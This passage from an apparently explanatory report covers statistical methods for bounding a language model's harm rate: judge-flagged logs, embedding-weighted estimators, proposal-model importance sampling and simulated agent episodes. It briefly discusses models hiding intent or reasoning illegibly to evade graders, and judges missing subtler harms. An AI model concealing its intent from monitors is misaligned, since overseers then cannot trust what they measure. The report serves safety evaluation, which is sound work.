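If the harm rate is θ and the judge catches a fraction s of harms, the flagged rate is at least sθ. Dividing an upper bound on the flagged rate by s therefore gives an upper bound on the harm rate. The arithmetic is the same as for late harm reports. If the judge catches 80% of harms, the bound for the example log rises from 0.0030 to 0.0037.

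The analyst also has to estimate s. Suppose human reviewers collect 50 harmful replies without using the judge, and the judge flags 40 of them. To keep 95% confidence overall, the analyst can allow a 2.5% error probability for s and 2.5% for the flagged rate. The lower limit on s is then 66%, the upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.0037, and the bound on the harm rate is 0.0056.

False alarms can't make the bound too low, but they can make it too high to use for certification. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would flag about ten in 100,000, which raises the bound from 0.00003 to 0.00017 even before it is divided by s. People can remove most of this error with little effort by reviewing the flagged replies.

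A more serious problem is that s, the share of harmful replies the judge catches, may be lower for the new model. Reviewers usually test a judge on the old model's harmful replies, and the new model's may be subtler. If the judge catches 80% of the old model's harmful replies but only 40% of the new model's, the corrected bound can be too low in 22% of logs instead of 5%.

Some harms are also hard to detect from the reply alone. OpenAI's graders read the model's written reasoning to detect several kinds of deception, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

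### Reusing human labels without token probabilities

Sometimes only people can judge the outcome reliably, and they have labelled replies from the old model but not the new one. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use an automated judge on both sets of replies and correct it with the human labels. If g is the human label and ĝ the judge's prediction, their estimate is

(1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(new reply j) + Σᵢ vᵢ [g(old reply i) − ĝ(old reply i)]

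This resembles the doubly robust estimator, but the weights vᵢ come from text embeddings instead of token probabilities. An embedding represents each prompt and reply as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The method chooses weights that add up to 1 and make the old replies resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by optimal transport, the smallest total distance that the weight would have to move to turn one set into the other.

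With equal weights, the estimate would be biased whenever the judge's average error differs between the two models. Xiang and colleagues compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two replies. The aim was to estimate how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo beat a group of other models. The average errors were, in percentage points:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
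|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport weights | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Equal weights | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Estimated importance weights, doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| One large judge, no correction | 15.3 | 22.8 |

This is a clear improvement for win rates, but even the smallest of these errors is ten times as large as a harm rate of 0.1%. The method also gives no confidence bound, and its estimate is zero if none of the labelled replies is harmful and the judge predicts no harm.

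The theory assumes that the old replies cover the same region of the embedding as the new ones, and that the judge's error changes smoothly across it. Smoothness is a risky assumption for rare harm. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that two texts that differ only in a negation can be close together in an embedding but have completely different consequences. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose could have the same effect. The error from the labelled sample also shrinks slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is the number of dimensions in which the embeddings actually vary. With d = 5, halving that error takes 32 times as many labels.

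### Sampling from a deliberately chosen model

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one harmless answer doesn't show that the prompt is safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

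To measure such rates with fewer samples, the researchers draw answers from a proposal model, which gives harmful answers more often than the model they are testing. If p is the tested model, g the proposal model and Y the judge's verdict, the estimated probability of harm for prompt c is

(1/k) Σᵢ [p(yᵢ|c) / g(yᵢ|c)] Yᵢ

Importance sampling from a proposal model uses the inverse-propensity estimator, but the analyst chooses the logging policy. Weighting whole texts then helps, because harmful answers are common under the proposal model and so have small weights. An ideal proposal model would give only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal the tested model's probability of harm, so one sample would be enough to find it.

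Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples using real proposal models. Ordinary sampling with 500 samples would produce no harmful answer 95% of the time. Overall, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Even an accurate estimate does not guarantee that the harm rate is low. The average weight is 1, so the maximum weight is at least 1, and the guaranteed direct bounds from 500 samples can't be lower than about 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 60 times the rate in question.

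The researchers compared the two methods only on requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced some harm, so the evidence for accuracy also doesn't cover much lower harm rates. Some of their other estimates are below one in a billion, which ordinary sampling can't confirm.

The method estimates the risk of one prompt at a time, and small changes in wording can greatly alter that risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of harm from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A deployed model's harm rate may therefore depend mostly on how often it receives a few dangerous wordings, and taking more samples per prompt doesn't reduce the uncertainty about that frequency. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous kinds of prompt more often and correcting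 for the oversampling afterwards, which would be importance weighting applied to the prompts.

### Conversations and agents

Rerunning a single reply with the new model leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged, including the old model's earlier replies, so it can't show what the user would have written or what a tool would have returned if the new model had handled the conversation from the start. In preliminary tests on ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. Simulating several turns is likely to matter more for agents, which work through long tasks by running code, visiting websites or using other tools.

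In principle, importance weighting can handle a whole episode. The users and tools respond to a given history in the same way under both policies, so their probabilities cancel. What remains is a product over the agent's steps:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | history) / h(aₜ | history)

Each step is a text, so these weights vary even more than those of single replies. Liu and colleagues measured them on four public tests, including online shopping and household tasks in a text-based world. The natural logarithm of the weight reached magnitudes between 18 and 35, depending on the test. A magnitude of 18 corresponds to a factor of 66 million, and 35 to a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

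The researchers then tried to rank versions of an agent by their success. They scored each method by its rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a completely reversed one. Importance weighting averaged −0.61 over six comparisons. Self-normalized weighting averaged 0.48, but on the household tasks it couldn't rank the versions at all.

Their own method learns a simulator from the old agent's logs. The new agent chooses an action, the simulator generates what the agent would see next, and this repeats until the episode ends. A separate part of the model predicts the rewards. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.82, but five of the six comparisons involved only five versions of an agent, which differed in how often they acted at random. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.

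A good ranking doesn't require accurate values, and Liu and colleagues don't bound the total error. Their method also leaves out the old agent's action probabilities, which are usually unknown. This omission keeps the simulated episodes close to the logged ones, but the new harms may come from actions that the old agent never took. The simulator's predictions about the consequences of those actions would be guesses.

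In OpenAI's simulator for coding agents, a language model writes the tools' responses so that an unreleased agent can't damage live systems. Williams and colleagues tested it using about 120,000 records of employees' work with a coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then asked another model to pick the real episode from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated episode 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is almost the 50% expected from guessing.

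This is good evidence that typical episodes are realistic, but the test is insensitive to rare errors. If the simulator made an error in 1 episode in 1,000 and the other model detected every error, the figure would fall from 50% to only 49.95%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, those episodes could include every one that ends in harm.
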